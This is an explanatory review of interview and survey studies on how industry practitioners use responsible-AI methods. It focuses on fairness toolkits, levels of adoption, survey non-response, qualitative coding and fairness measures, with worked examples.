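# What Industry Practitioners Say About Using Safety and Responsible-AI Methods

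## What practitioner studies ask and which methods they cover

In practitioner studies, researchers use interviews, surveys and workshops to ask people in companies how they build machine-learning systems and what they do to keep those systems from causing harm. A practitioner is anyone in a company who works on a product or service that uses machine learning, including designers, product managers and compliance staff as well as engineers and data scientists. Companies tend to call their efforts to prevent harm responsible AI (RAI), which covers fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and safety.

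Universities and company research groups have published many methods for this work. Publication shows, at best, that a method did what its inventors wanted under the conditions they chose. To find out whether anyone in industry uses it, researchers have to observe practitioners or ask them. Most ask practitioners whether they use the method and, if not, why. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, found 161 studies of this general kind, published between 2019 and August 2025.

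### The methods

Bias measurement compares how a model treats different groups, such as how often a lending model rejects creditworthy women compared with creditworthy men. Bias mitigation changes the training data, the training procedure or the model's outputs to reduce these differences. Fairness toolkits, such as IBM's AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, are software libraries that provide methods for both.

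Adversarial machine learning is the study of how an attacker can fool, corrupt or steal a model and how its owner can prevent that. For example, an attacker might alter an image just enough that a classifier mislabels it, and a defender might prepare for this by training the model on altered images. An attacker might also slip bad examples into the training data, which a defender might screen for.

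Explanation tools estimate why a model produced a particular output. Two well-known tools, LIME and SHAP, give each input feature, such as income or postcode, a score for how much it raised or lowered the prediction.

Documentation is the least technical family of methods. A model card describes what a model is for and how it performed in tests, and a datasheet similarly describes a dataset, including who collected it and how.

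Privacy methods limit what a model or a statistic reveals about individuals. Differential privacy adds a calculated amount of random noise, so the result is nearly the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Federated learning trains a shared model while the raw data stay on the devices or servers that hold them.

Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful or unwanted output. Safety evaluation is broader and often more standardised, in that a tester runs a fixed set of prompts or tasks and scores the results. Both matter most for generative models, which write text or make images, whereas developers designed the standard fairness libraries for models that output a label or a score.

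A study that asks only about named tools can miss people who use the same type of method without them. For example, a data scientist who compares error rates by sex in a spreadsheet is measuring bias without a fairness toolkit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, has a table of the public safety and RAI benchmarks on which the developers of seven prominent models had reported results. Most of the table is empty, and only one of the seven models, GPT-5.2, had a score on StrongREJECT, a public test of how well a model withstands attempts to get past its safeguards. Stanford HAI also notes that these companies run internal evaluations and red teaming, so they use this type of method even though, as far as the public record shows, they mostly don't use the published tests.

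### Four levels of use

Even when everyone agrees on the method, "use" can refer to any of four levels. A method is *known* if practitioners have heard of it and could say roughly what it does. It is *tried* once somebody has run it on the team's own work. It is in *routine use* when the team runs it as a normal part of the job, for example every time it retrains a model. It is *required before release* when the product cannot ship without it.

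A hypothetical team of five at a bank maintains a model that approves loans. All five have heard of Fairlearn. Last spring one of them installed it, compared approval rates for men and women, and put a chart in a slide deck. The team has retrained the model four times since without repeating the comparison, and the bank's release checklist does not mention it.

Reported use of fairness toolkits can depend on what researchers ask and who answers. Suppose all five members of a team know of fairness toolkits, and the team has used one, but not regularly and not as a release requirement. The team counts as a user if a researcher asks whether it has ever used a toolkit and the person answering knows that it has. It counts as a non-user if the researcher asks about regular use or release requirements. With enough teams like this one, one researcher could truthfully report that most companies have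 used fairness toolkits, and another that hardly any use them regularly.

Studies cover different levels of this scale. When Deng and colleagues write that awareness of RAI has grown, they are describing the lowest level, where practitioners recognise that RAI exists and matters, whether or not they take part in it. In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) focus on the step from trying a fairness toolkit to using it routinely. They advise managers to build toolkits into daily workflows so that using them becomes a habit, and vendors to supply interfaces that make this easy.

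*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) uses a much stricter measure of adoption. It reports a survey, conducted in February and March 2024, of senior executives at 1,000 organisations with annual revenue of at least $499 million. The executives selected the risks that applied to their organisation, then said how far it had implemented various countermeasures, including red teaming and bias mitigation. A countermeasure scored 100 points if the organisation had put it fully into operation and zero otherwise, so a pilot project scored the same as no project. The average score was around 35, and 7% of organisations scored zero. Only 0.8% reached the top level, which requires an average of at least 87.5, equivalent to having seven out of every eight relevant countermeasures in full operation.

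The same executives also answered questions about governance, such as risk frameworks, procurement and training, and 9% of organisations reached the top level. Reuel and colleagues see the difference between 9% and 0.8% as a gap between planning and execution. There may well be such a gap, but the scoring exaggerates it, because organisations could earn 25, 50 or 75 points for partial progress on the governance questions and none for partial progress on the countermeasure questions. An organisation halfway along on everything would score 50 on governance and zero on countermeasures.

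Other surveys use less demanding scales. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the AI Index, describes a McKinsey survey with four levels of responsible-AI maturity. Companies at the lowest level have already developed some foundational practices, those at level 2 are integrating them, and those at level 3 have all the necessary practices in place. The global average was 2.3 in 2025, up from 2 the year before. That average suggests more progress than the figure of 0.8% at the top level, but the two are compatible because they measure different levels of use.

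### The studies so far

About two-thirds of the studies that Deng and colleagues found date from 2023 or later. They count two studies from 2019, 11 from 2020, 21 from 2022, 37 from 2023, 49 from 2024 and 21 from 2025 up to their August cut-off. They give no figure for 2021, but subtracting the other years from their total leaves 20.

The evidence is older than its publication dates suggest, because papers appear well after the interviews they report. One 2025 paper in the review, by Emmanuelle Vaast, draws on interviews with the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. Most of the 161 studies also concern traditional predictive models and don't focus specifically on generative AI. Researchers have continued to study practitioners since the review's cut-off. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (November 2026) is another interview study, in a field so small that it describes job titles and technologies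 only in general terms to protect participants.

Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the 161 studies. These studies had 27 participants on average, or about 2,900 interviewees in total if nobody took part twice. Surveys were used in 28 studies and averaged 201 respondents, but their sizes varied widely, and a few had around 1,000. Another 26 studies used workshops, typically with about a dozen people, and 18 of those also included interviews.

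Few studies observed practitioners directly. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks questions as they go. Only two ran controlled experiments, the design best suited to showing that a particular tool or form of training changes what practitioners do. Nearly all the evidence in this literature about who uses which methods therefore comes from what people say about their own practice or their team's.

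Participants come mostly from the United States and Europe, and only nine of the studies included anyone from Asia. Although that skew is clear, the exact American share is uncertain because Deng and colleagues give two very different figures for it. (They make at least one other error in their descriptive statistics, where the standard deviation for the size of interview studies is too large for the range they report.) The range of jobs is also narrow. Researchers have talked mainly to machine-learning engineers, RAI specialists and user-experience researchers, and much less to the lawyers, executives and procurement staff who also shape what a company does. Deng and colleagues also list the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among the places future studies need to reach.

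### How the review came together

Much of what follows relies on this one review, so it matters how the team found its papers. They began with 45 papers they already knew, more than a quarter of the final number. They then ran keyword searches in four computer-science databases and in others such as PubMed and Web of Science, though in this second group they read only the first 300 results for each query. Finally, they followed citations to and from the papers they had found until they found no new ones.

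To be included, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, use empirical methods with human participants, include people from industry, and concern AI specifically rather than software in general. The requirement for human participants excludes some useful evidence, such as a company's published case study of its own fairness work, unless someone interviewed, surveyed or observed the people involved.

Two of the authors read and annotated the papers without generative AI and grouped the findings into themes, which the whole team then discussed and revised. Deng and colleagues report that more than 120 of the 161 papers describe RAI work as a low priority within companies. This count shows how often researchers encounter that complaint. It is weaker evidence of how many companies give RAI work low priority, because researchers who look for obstacles by interviewing people frustrated enough to volunteer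 will tend to find them.

The review's authors also have ties to the work they assess. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published papers that met the criteria for inclusion. One of the five, Hanna Wallach, co-wrote Microsoft's 2020 technical report on Fairlearn, a toolkit whose uptake the review discusses. Such ties are not unusual, because the people who know this literature best wrote it, and a research group inside a large technology company can reach practitioners whom outsiders cannot. But the team was partly assessing its own work and the industry that employs most of its members, which is relevant when the review reports progress, for instance that fairness testing has become more established since 2023.

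The review covers the method families unevenly, which seems to come from its search terms. Deng and colleagues set out to include privacy and security along with fairness, transparency and safety. The search string in their appendix includes words such as "fairness", "bias", "ethics" and "harm", but no terms for security, robustness, privacy, explanation or documentation. It does include "safety" and "red team", but a paper that matched only on those words also needed "alignment", "decision-making" or "autonomous" in its abstract, which would exclude many studies of chatbot testing.

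The queries varied somewhat between databases, and the starting set and citation trail made up for some of their omissions. The review includes many studies of explanation tools and documentation, and several on privacy. The starting set and citation trail do not seem to have filled the gap on defences against attacks. The reference list contains no interview or survey study of how companies protect their models from adversarial machine learning, although such studies exist, so the review barely covers this family of methods.

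## How an interview or survey becomes a finding

Nearly all of this evidence consists of people's own accounts, so this section follows one study from the first invitation to the published percentages. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews about fairness with 35 practitioners from 25 teams at 10 companies, followed by an anonymous survey that 267 practitioners answered. The study predates the current generative models, but researchers still compare newer surveys with it, and the paper describes the procedure in enough detail to show where information was lost.

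### Recruiting

A random sample of practitioners would require a list of everyone in industry who works on machine learning, and nobody has one. Software engineering researchers have the same problem. Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, examined 120 papers from four leading venues and identified 204 choices of whom or what to study, about 8% of which were made at random. They don't think the lack of random selection disqualifies the rest, because an interviewer often learns more from people chosen for what they know than from people chosen at random.

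Holstein and colleagues used snowball sampling, recruiting through contacts who then pass the invitation on. They searched the news for stories about biased products and wrote to members of the teams responsible. They also emailed contacts at more than 30 companies. They asked everyone to forward the invitation, and asked interviewees again at the end of each interview. Snowballing reaches people who aren't on any list, but it favours the well connected, as Baltes and Ralph point out, and can leave researchers with a small group who mostly know one another. It will probably miss people with few contacts in the field, such as an engineer who works alone at a small insurer and has never been to a fairness workshop.

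Many of the contacts declined to take part. Some feared that the press would identify their company, and some distrusted researchers, who had gained from criticising companies' products without helping to fix them. Others worried that discussing details would reveal trade secrets.

These refusals are unlikely to be random. A team with an embarrassing bias problem has more to fear from the press, and a team with unusually good methods may have more secrets to protect. The teams that refused could therefore include some with worse practices and some with better practices than the teams interviewed.

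### Questioning

The interviews were semi-structured: the researchers prepared questions but left room for follow-ups. They began with six exploratory half-hour conversations with product managers, and deliberately did not define "fairness" unless a manager asked. When a manager couldn't recall any fairness problems, the researchers asked whether any might have gone undetected, and whether anything else surprising had happened. Some managers then realised they did have a relevant experience, which they would not have reported on a questionnaire.

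The 29 main interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and went through product development stage by stage, from collecting data to fixing problems in the finished product. At each stage, the researchers asked about specific past episodes, such as a time when the team had discovered a fairness issue, and then asked how the team had decided what to do. Such questions are harder to answer with a platitude than "Do you take fairness seriously?", although people can still misremember or make themselves look better than they were.

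The researchers next asked interviewees to imagine themselves back in the same episode, this time with a magical oracle that would answer any question. They wanted people to describe what they needed without limiting themselves to what they thought existing tools could do. For each question an interviewee came up with, the researchers asked whether and how the interviewee's team currently tried to answer it.

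The follow-up question matters more than the oracle question for learning what teams use, because it brings the conversation back to what they actually do. The oracle question produces a list of wishes, and a team that wishes for a tool might not use it once it exists.

### From recordings to themes

Holstein and colleagues transcribed about 25 hours of interview audio, removed identifying details and promised to destroy the recordings. They also let interviewees review their quotes and published only those they had explicit permission to use. They note that the quotes may therefore come from a narrower range of products than the findings do. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), another interview study, the researchers deleted their recordings after transcription. Fewer people would talk without such promises, but once the recordings are gone, no outsider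 can check what an interviewee said or how they said it.

Researchers then code the transcripts by attaching a short label to each relevant passage. Holstein and colleagues did this by affinity diagramming. They grouped similar remarks on an online whiteboard, without a fixed list of categories, and then combined the groups into increasingly broad themes.

Researchers lose detail each time they group remarks into broader themes. Suppose one engineer says that the legal department forbids storing customers' ethnicity, and another says that the company knows only customers' postcodes. Both remarks could reasonably go under the theme "lacks demographic data". A reader who sees only that theme can't tell that the first engineer needs a change of policy, while the second might need a method that works with neighbourhood averages.

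*The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of how computer scientists use leaderboards for language models, illustrates how much coding condenses interviews. Its author labelled 210 passages with 71 different codes, then reduced these to six themes. One person did all of this, so another researcher might have arrived at different themes.

Different researchers analyzing the same interviews would probably reach some of the same findings. Armstrong and colleagues (1997) asked six researchers to identify the themes in the same focus-group transcript. They agreed closely on the basic themes but organized them differently. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), three teams coded interviews independently, using somewhat different procedures, and reported that their interpretations converged. They expect that other researchers repeating the study would find similar themes but not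 identical results. So the broad themes of an interview study seem safer to rely on than its exact categories or the number of categories.

Some researchers measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders would agree on half the passages by chance but actually agree on 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

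*Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) explains that researchers have long disagreed about whether to measure agreement between coders. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* declines to report a score, on the grounds that it would suggest the data contain a single truth. Many researchers instead describe their own background and how it may have shaped their reading. *Performing Rigor* (2026), which draws on 919 publications that cite McDonald and colleagues, warns that this can become a formality too. A high kappa shows only that two people applied the same labels consistently. The labels could still fail to capture what the interviewee meant, and the interviewee could still have been wrong.

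### What interviews can establish

One credible account is enough to show that a reason for not using a method exists and how it works. For example, a data scientist in automated hiring told Holstein and colleagues that the team had no better data, so it built a tool to estimate people's sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses. The team then decided against using the tool because it was unreliable. This account shows that indifference isn't the only reason teams leave bias unmeasured.

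Researchers can also estimate how likely they are to hear a given reason. If a share *p* of practitioners would mention it, and the researchers interview *n* of them at random, the chance that it comes up at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) cites a calculation of this kind, in which six interviews have a better than 99% chance of revealing an idea shared by 55% of a population (1 − 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.992). By the same formula, 35 interviews would have about a 97% chance of revealing a reason held by 10% of practitioners, but only about a 50% chance of revealing one held by 2%.

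The formula assumes random sampling, which these studies don't use. It also assumes that everyone who holds a reason will mention it. Guest and colleagues stress that a theme may apply to someone who doesn't bring it up, so if five of 35 interviewees mention a problem, it would be a mistake to infer that only those five have it.

Researchers often stop interviewing when new interviews no longer add anything, a point they call saturation. Guest and colleagues propose that researchers count the distinct themes in the first four to six interviews, then stop if the number of new themes in the next two or three is no more than 5% of that count. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) reports that there is no agreed minimum number of interviews, although saturation often comes early. In one earlier set of 60 interviews that Guest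 and colleagues describe, 92% of the themes had appeared by the twelfth.

Saturation applies only to the kind of people the researchers reached. After 30 interviews with fairness enthusiasts, another enthusiast may well add nothing new, but the researchers still won't have heard from a sceptic.

Interviews can't establish how common a reason is. In the 2019 study, "most interviewees" doesn't mean "most companies", because six of the 35 people worked on the same team, and a count of interviewees would count that team six times. The researchers interviewed teammates on purpose, to hear how the same work looked from different roles, which is a good way to understand one team.

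### Counting in a survey

To find out how common their themes were, Holstein and colleagues turned them into an online survey. They emailed it to contacts at more than 40 companies, asked them to pass it on, and posted it on social media and in online machine learning communities. Of the 287 people who started the survey, 267 completed at least one section beyond the background questions, and the researchers analysed their responses.

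The survey's answer options came from the interviews. A fixed list makes answers easy to count, and respondents may recognise a problem on it that they wouldn't have thought to mention. But a reason that no interviewee had given could enter the results only if a respondent typed it into a free-text box.

The survey also branched, so respondents saw only the questions that applied to them, and the percentages have different denominators. For example, among the 21% of respondents whose teams had tried to address a fairness problem, 73% reported collecting more training data, the most common approach. That is about 41 of the 267 respondents, or about 15%, so citing 73% as the share of all respondents would overstate it by a factor of almost five.

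A larger problem is that the researchers recruited for the survey in much the same way as for the interviews. If the interviews over-represented people who care about fairness, the survey probably did too, so the survey's agreement with the interviews is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The same doubt affects comparisons over time. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues in which a larger share of respondents considered fairness important than in 2019. Oldfield and colleagues think this suggests that practitioners have moved towards prioritising fairness, but acknowledge that the two samples differ. They may be right, and other studies also suggest such a shift, but neither sample was random, so some of the increase could come from who answered.

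### The people who didn't answer

In a hypothetical survey, researchers invite 200 practitioners and 30 respond. Of those 30, 24 (80%) say they use a certain method.

Suppose first that the 30 are a random sample from a large population. The only uncertainty then comes from the luck of the draw, and a standard way to express it is the 95% Wilson interval. With a sample share of 0.8, a sample size of 30 and the usual multiplier of 1.96, the calculation is:

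centre = (0.8 + 1.96² / (2 × 30)) / (1 + 1.96² / 30) ≈ 0.766

half-width = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30 + 1.96² / (4 × 30²)) / (1 + 1.96² / 30) ≈ 0.139

The interval therefore runs from about 63% to 90%. That is wide, but it would still justify saying that most practitioners use the method.

If we don't assume that the 30 are typical, the true share among the 200 people invited could be anywhere from 12% to 97%, even if all 30 told the truth, because nobody knows what the other 170 do. The low figure assumes that none of the 170 use the method (24 / 200), and the high figure assumes that all of them do ((24 + 170) / 200).

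Dominitz and Manski (2024) give the general version of this calculation for election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. The true share is the share among respondents times the response rate, plus the share among non-respondents times the non-response rate. The survey doesn't measure the share among non-respondents, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. With a share of 0.80 among respondents and a response rate of 0.15, the true share is at least 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12 and at most 0.12 + 0.85 = 0.97. The difference between these bounds always equals the non-response rate.

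A bigger survey doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by non-response. If the researchers invite 2,000 people, 300 answer and 240 say yes, the Wilson interval narrows to about 75% to 84%. But with no assumptions about how the other 1,700 would have answered, the share of all 2,000 who would say yes could still be anywhere from 12% to 97%.

These bounds are a worst case, and actual errors are usually smaller. Dominitz and Manski discuss a New York Times/Siena poll from summer 2024 that reached 1,532 voters after calls to more than 113,000. The published margin of error was 2.8 percentage points. Their formula, which allows for any possible difference between respondents and non-respondents, gives about 49 percentage points. Election polls don't miss by nearly that much, so the two groups evidently differ less than they could. But pollsters can check their polls against election results, and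 there is no comparable count of which companies test for bias.

To narrow the range, researchers have to assume something about the people who didn't answer. In the invented survey, it seems reasonable to assume that non-respondents are no more likely than respondents to use the method, since people who use a method have more reason to answer questions about it. Then at most 80% of the 170 non-respondents, or 136 people, use it, and the true share is between 12% and (24 + 136) / 200 = 80%. Under this assumption, the survey's headline figure of 80% is the highest possible value, so it is a poor best guess.

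Nobody can calculate even the widest bounds for the 2019 survey. Its invitation circulated through forwarded emails and public posts, so there was no way to know how many people saw it and ignored it.

### Champions and everyone else

Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees may have been "unusually motivated". The researchers had approached teams that the press had already criticised for bias, and many interviewees had put a lot of effort into fairness, sometimes on their own time and without management's support. Holstein and colleagues suggest reading their findings as obstacles people face even when they try, which seems right. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who make no effort on fairness.

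Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, sought out "non-champions", practitioners who are not personally committed to responsible AI (RAI) and have no formal role in it. They call everyone else "champions". (Kenneth Holstein also co-authored this study.) Between April and November 2023, they sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that wanted to spread RAI practices, and talked to some of the staff. The organisation did not allow recording, so they worked from more than 50 pages of notes.

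The organisation had templates, training and a governance team that actively coached people, but most of its data scientists did as little as they could. One skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template and completed only the section on data sources, which helped with the task at hand. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if someone made her. Another team filled them in after the fact to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

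The researchers studied one organisation and saw meetings rather than daily work. Still, they observed a different obstacle from the lack of time and good tools that motivated interviewees tend to describe. These data scientists had tools and help available but didn't see how either was relevant to them.

For a second study, Nahar and colleagues recruited practitioners through LinkedIn, Twitter and a large Slack community for data scientists. They advertised the study as being about evaluating machine-learning models in general, so as not to attract only people who already cared about RAI. The screening survey asked about AI ethics and fairness, among other topics, and the researchers used the answers to filter out people with a strong interest in RAI, along with suspicious responses. The 291 responses yielded 29 usable participants, five of whom still turned out to be RAI champions. Only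 two openly dismissed RAI, though the researchers suspect that others felt the same way but were too polite to say so. Six more would have counted as supporters in a survey that asked only about attitudes, because they had called RAI important, but when asked about their past projects they described little that reflected it.

The researchers then tested a way to get non-champions interested. Each participant looked for possible harms in one of their own projects, first without help and then after reading short stories, written by a language model, about harm the system might cause. Some read ordinary stories and others "sticky" ones, designed to be surprising, concrete and severe. Average time on the task rose from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes with the sticky stories, and from 7.5 to 8.3 with the ordinary ones. Readers of the sticky stories also found more new kinds of harm, an average of 1.4 against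 0.3. Two coders labelled signs of reflection in what participants said while working, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.72.

This suggests that at least some of the indifference can change within an hour, with a researcher present. It is much less clear whether the change lasts. Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything in their work, and only nine replied. The six of them who had read sticky stories described concrete changes, such as stricter checks on training data.

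## Fairness testing and bias mitigation

Teams can test a model for bias with a toolkit or a few lines of code. Either way, they need to know what the model predicted for each person, what the right answer was, and which group the person belongs to. Many of the teams that researchers have interviewed lack the group data.

### From predictions to measures

Given all three columns, a fairness toolkit returns measures, numbers that compare how the model treats each group. It can also return an adjusted model. *From Expectation to Habit* divides adjustment methods into pre-processing (such as giving some training records more weight), in-processing (such as penalising unequal treatment during training) and post-processing (such as lowering the approval threshold for one group).

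Two of the most common measures are demographic parity and equalised odds. A model satisfies demographic parity if it approves the same share of each group. It satisfies equalised odds if it approves the same share of the qualified people in each group, and also the same share of the unqualified people. In symbols, where Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves someone, Y = 1 means that the person is qualified, and G is the person's group:

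demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

equalised odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 50 are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. In both groups the model approves 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
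| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and approved | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and approved | 5 | 8 |
| All approved | 45 | 24 |

The model satisfies equalised odds because its true positive and false positive rates are the same in both groups, but it fails demographic parity because it approves 45% of group A and 24% of group B.

No useful model can satisfy both measures when the groups have different shares of qualified people. If *t* is the approval rate for qualified people, *f* the rate for unqualified people, and *p* the share of a group that is qualified, then the model approves a share *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of the group. Under equalised odds, *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, so the gap between the groups' approval rates is (*t* − *f*) × (*p*A − *p*B), which here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The gap disappears only if both groups have the same share of qualified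 people, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the model doesn't distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones.

A team that wanted demographic parity could raise approvals in group B from 24 to 45. Only four qualified people in group B were turned down, so at least 17 of the 21 extra approvals would go to applicants labelled unqualified in the data. Whether that would be a mistake depends partly on where the data came from. If "qualified" reflects past decisions by biased loan officers, some of those 17 may be good borrowers, and no toolkit can detect this from the three columns. Bird, Dudík and Wallach (2020) therefore warn in *Fairlearn whitepaper* that nobody can fully "debias" a system, and describe the goal as reducing harm as far as possible.

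Toolkits offer many more measures, and these can conflict too. In the example, 40 of the 45 people approved in group A are qualified (89%), but only 16 of the 24 approved in group B are (67%). A data scientist who ran all three comparisons would get one pass and two failures, and still have to decide which comparison matters for loans.

Without group labels, the team can't compute any of these measures. It knows only that the model approved 56 of the 70 qualified applicants and 13 of the 130 unqualified ones. The team would see the same totals if the model had approved all 50 qualified people in group A and only six of the 20 in group B.

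### What teams reported in 2019

Missing demographic data was a common obstacle for the teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed. Many teams could collect it only for whole regions or organisations, if at all. Companies that make software for American schools, for example, typically can't collect it for individual pupils because of privacy law and school policies. In their survey, 70% of those asked about it said that tools for auditing without individual demographics would be very or extremely useful.

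A few teams had tried using regional or organisational data instead of individual data, but all of them soon gave up for lack of time and people. One interviewee pointed out that such data may also not reflect who uses a product, since a team might know a school's demographics and then discover that only its gifted pupils use the product. Researchers had already proposed encryption that would let a company use individual data for auditing and nothing else. Interviewees thought that persuading policymakers and others to trust this technology would be as much of a challenge as the technology itself.

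Teams also had to decide which groups to compare. A technical director said that people usually begin with ethnicity and gender, but that in essay-grading software the relevant distinction might be whether the writer is a native speaker. A toolkit can compare only groups that are labeled in the data, so a team would have to record which writers are native speakers before it could test for that difference.

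#### Changing the data

Many interviewees said their teams regarded the data as the most important place to intervene, whereas much of the fairness research at the time took the training data as given and tried to correct the model. In the survey, 65% of respondents said their team had some control over data collection and curation. Of those, 58% (about 38% of all respondents) said they already considered fairness at that stage, though a team could say this without having done much about it. Most interviewees said their team had no process for collecting balanced data, and one engineer compared current practice to the Wild West.

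Two interviewees on different image captioning teams disagreed about collecting more data. One described it as the default, while the other called it a last resort because of the cost. It also requires knowledge that a team may not have. One captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major celebrities from others. A developer explained that the team couldn't easily add pictures of Taiwanese stars because nobody on it knew what they looked like. Teams also had to guess how many extra examples they would need, and one developer said it could take two weeks to find out that the guess was wrong.

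Some teams fixed fairness problems by changing the product's design rather than the data or the model. When a captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, the team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional". Holstein and colleagues report that 40% of respondents had tried designs like this, which limit the worst-case harm. The 40% is probably of a subset, since only 21% of all respondents said their team had tried to address a fairness problem it had found.

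Some teams avoided fixing fairness problems because they feared side effects. One developer recalled changes that improved the fairness metrics but made the product worse for some users, and those users noticed. Several teams preferred small patches, such as blocking particular outputs, but these were sometimes unfair to another group of users. Tools for predicting such side effects were among the most popular suggestions in the survey, with 71% of respondents saying they would be very or extremely useful.

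#### Finding out late

Interviewees often said that their teams looked for security risks in advance but looked for bias mainly after a customer had complained or a journalist had written about it. One software engineer said you find out "if someone raises hell online". Among survey respondents, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious problems only after release.

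The survey asked 63% of respondents whether their team had ever found a potential fairness problem in its products, and 49% of those asked said yes. Of those who said no, 80% suspected there might be problems they had missed, and 55% thought there probably or definitely were.

One reason may be that few teams measured bias routinely. Among respondents who were asked, 23% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had fairness metrics, and 20% said the same of automated fairness tests. These are the study's most direct figures on routine use, but only 26% of the 267 respondents, about 69 people, got the questions. Roughly 16 of them had metrics and 14 had automated tests. That is 6% and 5% of all 267 respondents, but some of the people who weren't asked may also have had metrics or tests, though this was probably less likely given how the survey branched.

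#### Products that the measures don't fit

Several teams had searched the research literature for a fairness measure and found none that suited their product. Demographic parity and equalised odds work best when a system gives out something limited, such as loans or job interviews. Researchers call unfairness in how these are given out *allocative harm*. A search engine or chatbot is more likely to cause *representational harm*, for example by repeating a stereotype.

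One company found that an image search for "CEO" returned mostly white men. Image search has no applicants to approve or reject, and it isn't obvious what the correct results would be. They could match the current share of women among chief executives, match the share of women in the population, or show a wide variety of people. The team experimented with changing the results and learned from user studies that many people considered this unethical manipulation and expected image search to show the world as it is.

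Chatbots are also hard to test because a reply that is harmless by itself may be offensive as a response to what the user just wrote. An interviewee who worked on chatbots wanted a way to simulate whole conversations and pick out the risky ones. A manager in educational software drew a comparison with drug trials, where researchers expect a treatment to affect some groups differently and test it on people to find out how. Both wanted to test the whole product in use, whereas the standard measures compare one model's outputs with a list of right answers. This difference has probably become more important since 2019, because companies now build many more products on generative models.

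### Practitioners with a toolkit in front of them

Fairness toolkits were only just appearing when Holstein and colleagues did their interviews. Two years later, Lee and Singh (2021) used a focus group, interviews and an anonymous survey to compare six open-source toolkits with what practitioners needed. According to *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of the research, Lee and Singh found that the toolkits were hard to learn and that practitioners had little guidance on adopting them. To provide some of that guidance, *Fairness Testing* lists 41 open-source tools.

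Thirunahari's class slides on Lee and Singh's paper list other gaps between the toolkits and practitioners' needs. Some toolkits presented too many results and others oversimplified them. Practitioners also found it hard to fit the toolkits into their existing systems, got little advice on what to do about any bias they found, and needed a "translation" of the results for non-technical colleagues.

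For *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), researchers had 20 practitioners use fairness toolkits to make important decisions in a simulated scenario, then turned their feedback into a rubric for evaluating such tools. In 2022, Wesley Deng, who later led the review of 161 studies, and colleagues asked industry practitioners to think aloud while they learned and used two fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn. The team then ran an anonymous survey to see how widely the findings applied. The practitioners knew they lacked subject-matter expertise and wanted help from people who had it.

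Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, draw from this earlier work the worrying finding that participants often redefined their task to suit the toolkit. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to rank patients by urgency, but the toolkit's measures need a yes-or-no decision. The data scientist might pick a cut-off, label everyone above it "urgent" and test those labels. The result may look fine even if the model ranks one group's patients too low among the urgent cases, which makes them wait longer.

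#### Before and after a tutorial

Balayn and colleagues studied whether fairness toolkits change what practitioners do. Between April and June 2022 they recruited 30 practitioners, of whom 11 had used Fairlearn, nine had used AIF360 and 10 had no practical experience with fairness methods. According to the study's supplement, 14 worked on applications, eight in research and eight in both.

All participants investigated whether machine learning could help a hospital predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They worked with a real dataset and explained each step aloud, and the researchers had code ready for common steps to save time. The 20 experienced participants had their usual toolkit available. The 10 newcomers worked without a toolkit, then had a tutorial on AIF360 or Fairlearn and did a similar task for an insurer that wanted to predict how much medical care people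 would use.

Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not readily think about fairness. Afterwards, they compared fairness measures, weighed them against accuracy and suggested ways to reduce the bias they found. The experienced participants mostly valued toolkits for saving time and for helping them explain fairness to colleagues who don't code.

It is hard to say how much of the newcomers' improvement came from the toolkit. They had also just had a lesson on fairness and answered an interviewer's questions about it, and no comparison group did both tasks without the tutorial. Some participants credited the conversation more than the software. One said they wouldn't have thought of some of the issues without the interviewer's questions.

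Twelve of the 30 participants ran every measure the toolkit offered without asking what each one meant, and accepted the model once certain numbers looked good enough. They were six of the 10 newcomers, four of the nine participants with some experience of fairness and two of the 11 with the most. In the loan example above, such a person would see one pass and two failures and have no basis for deciding which result to act on.

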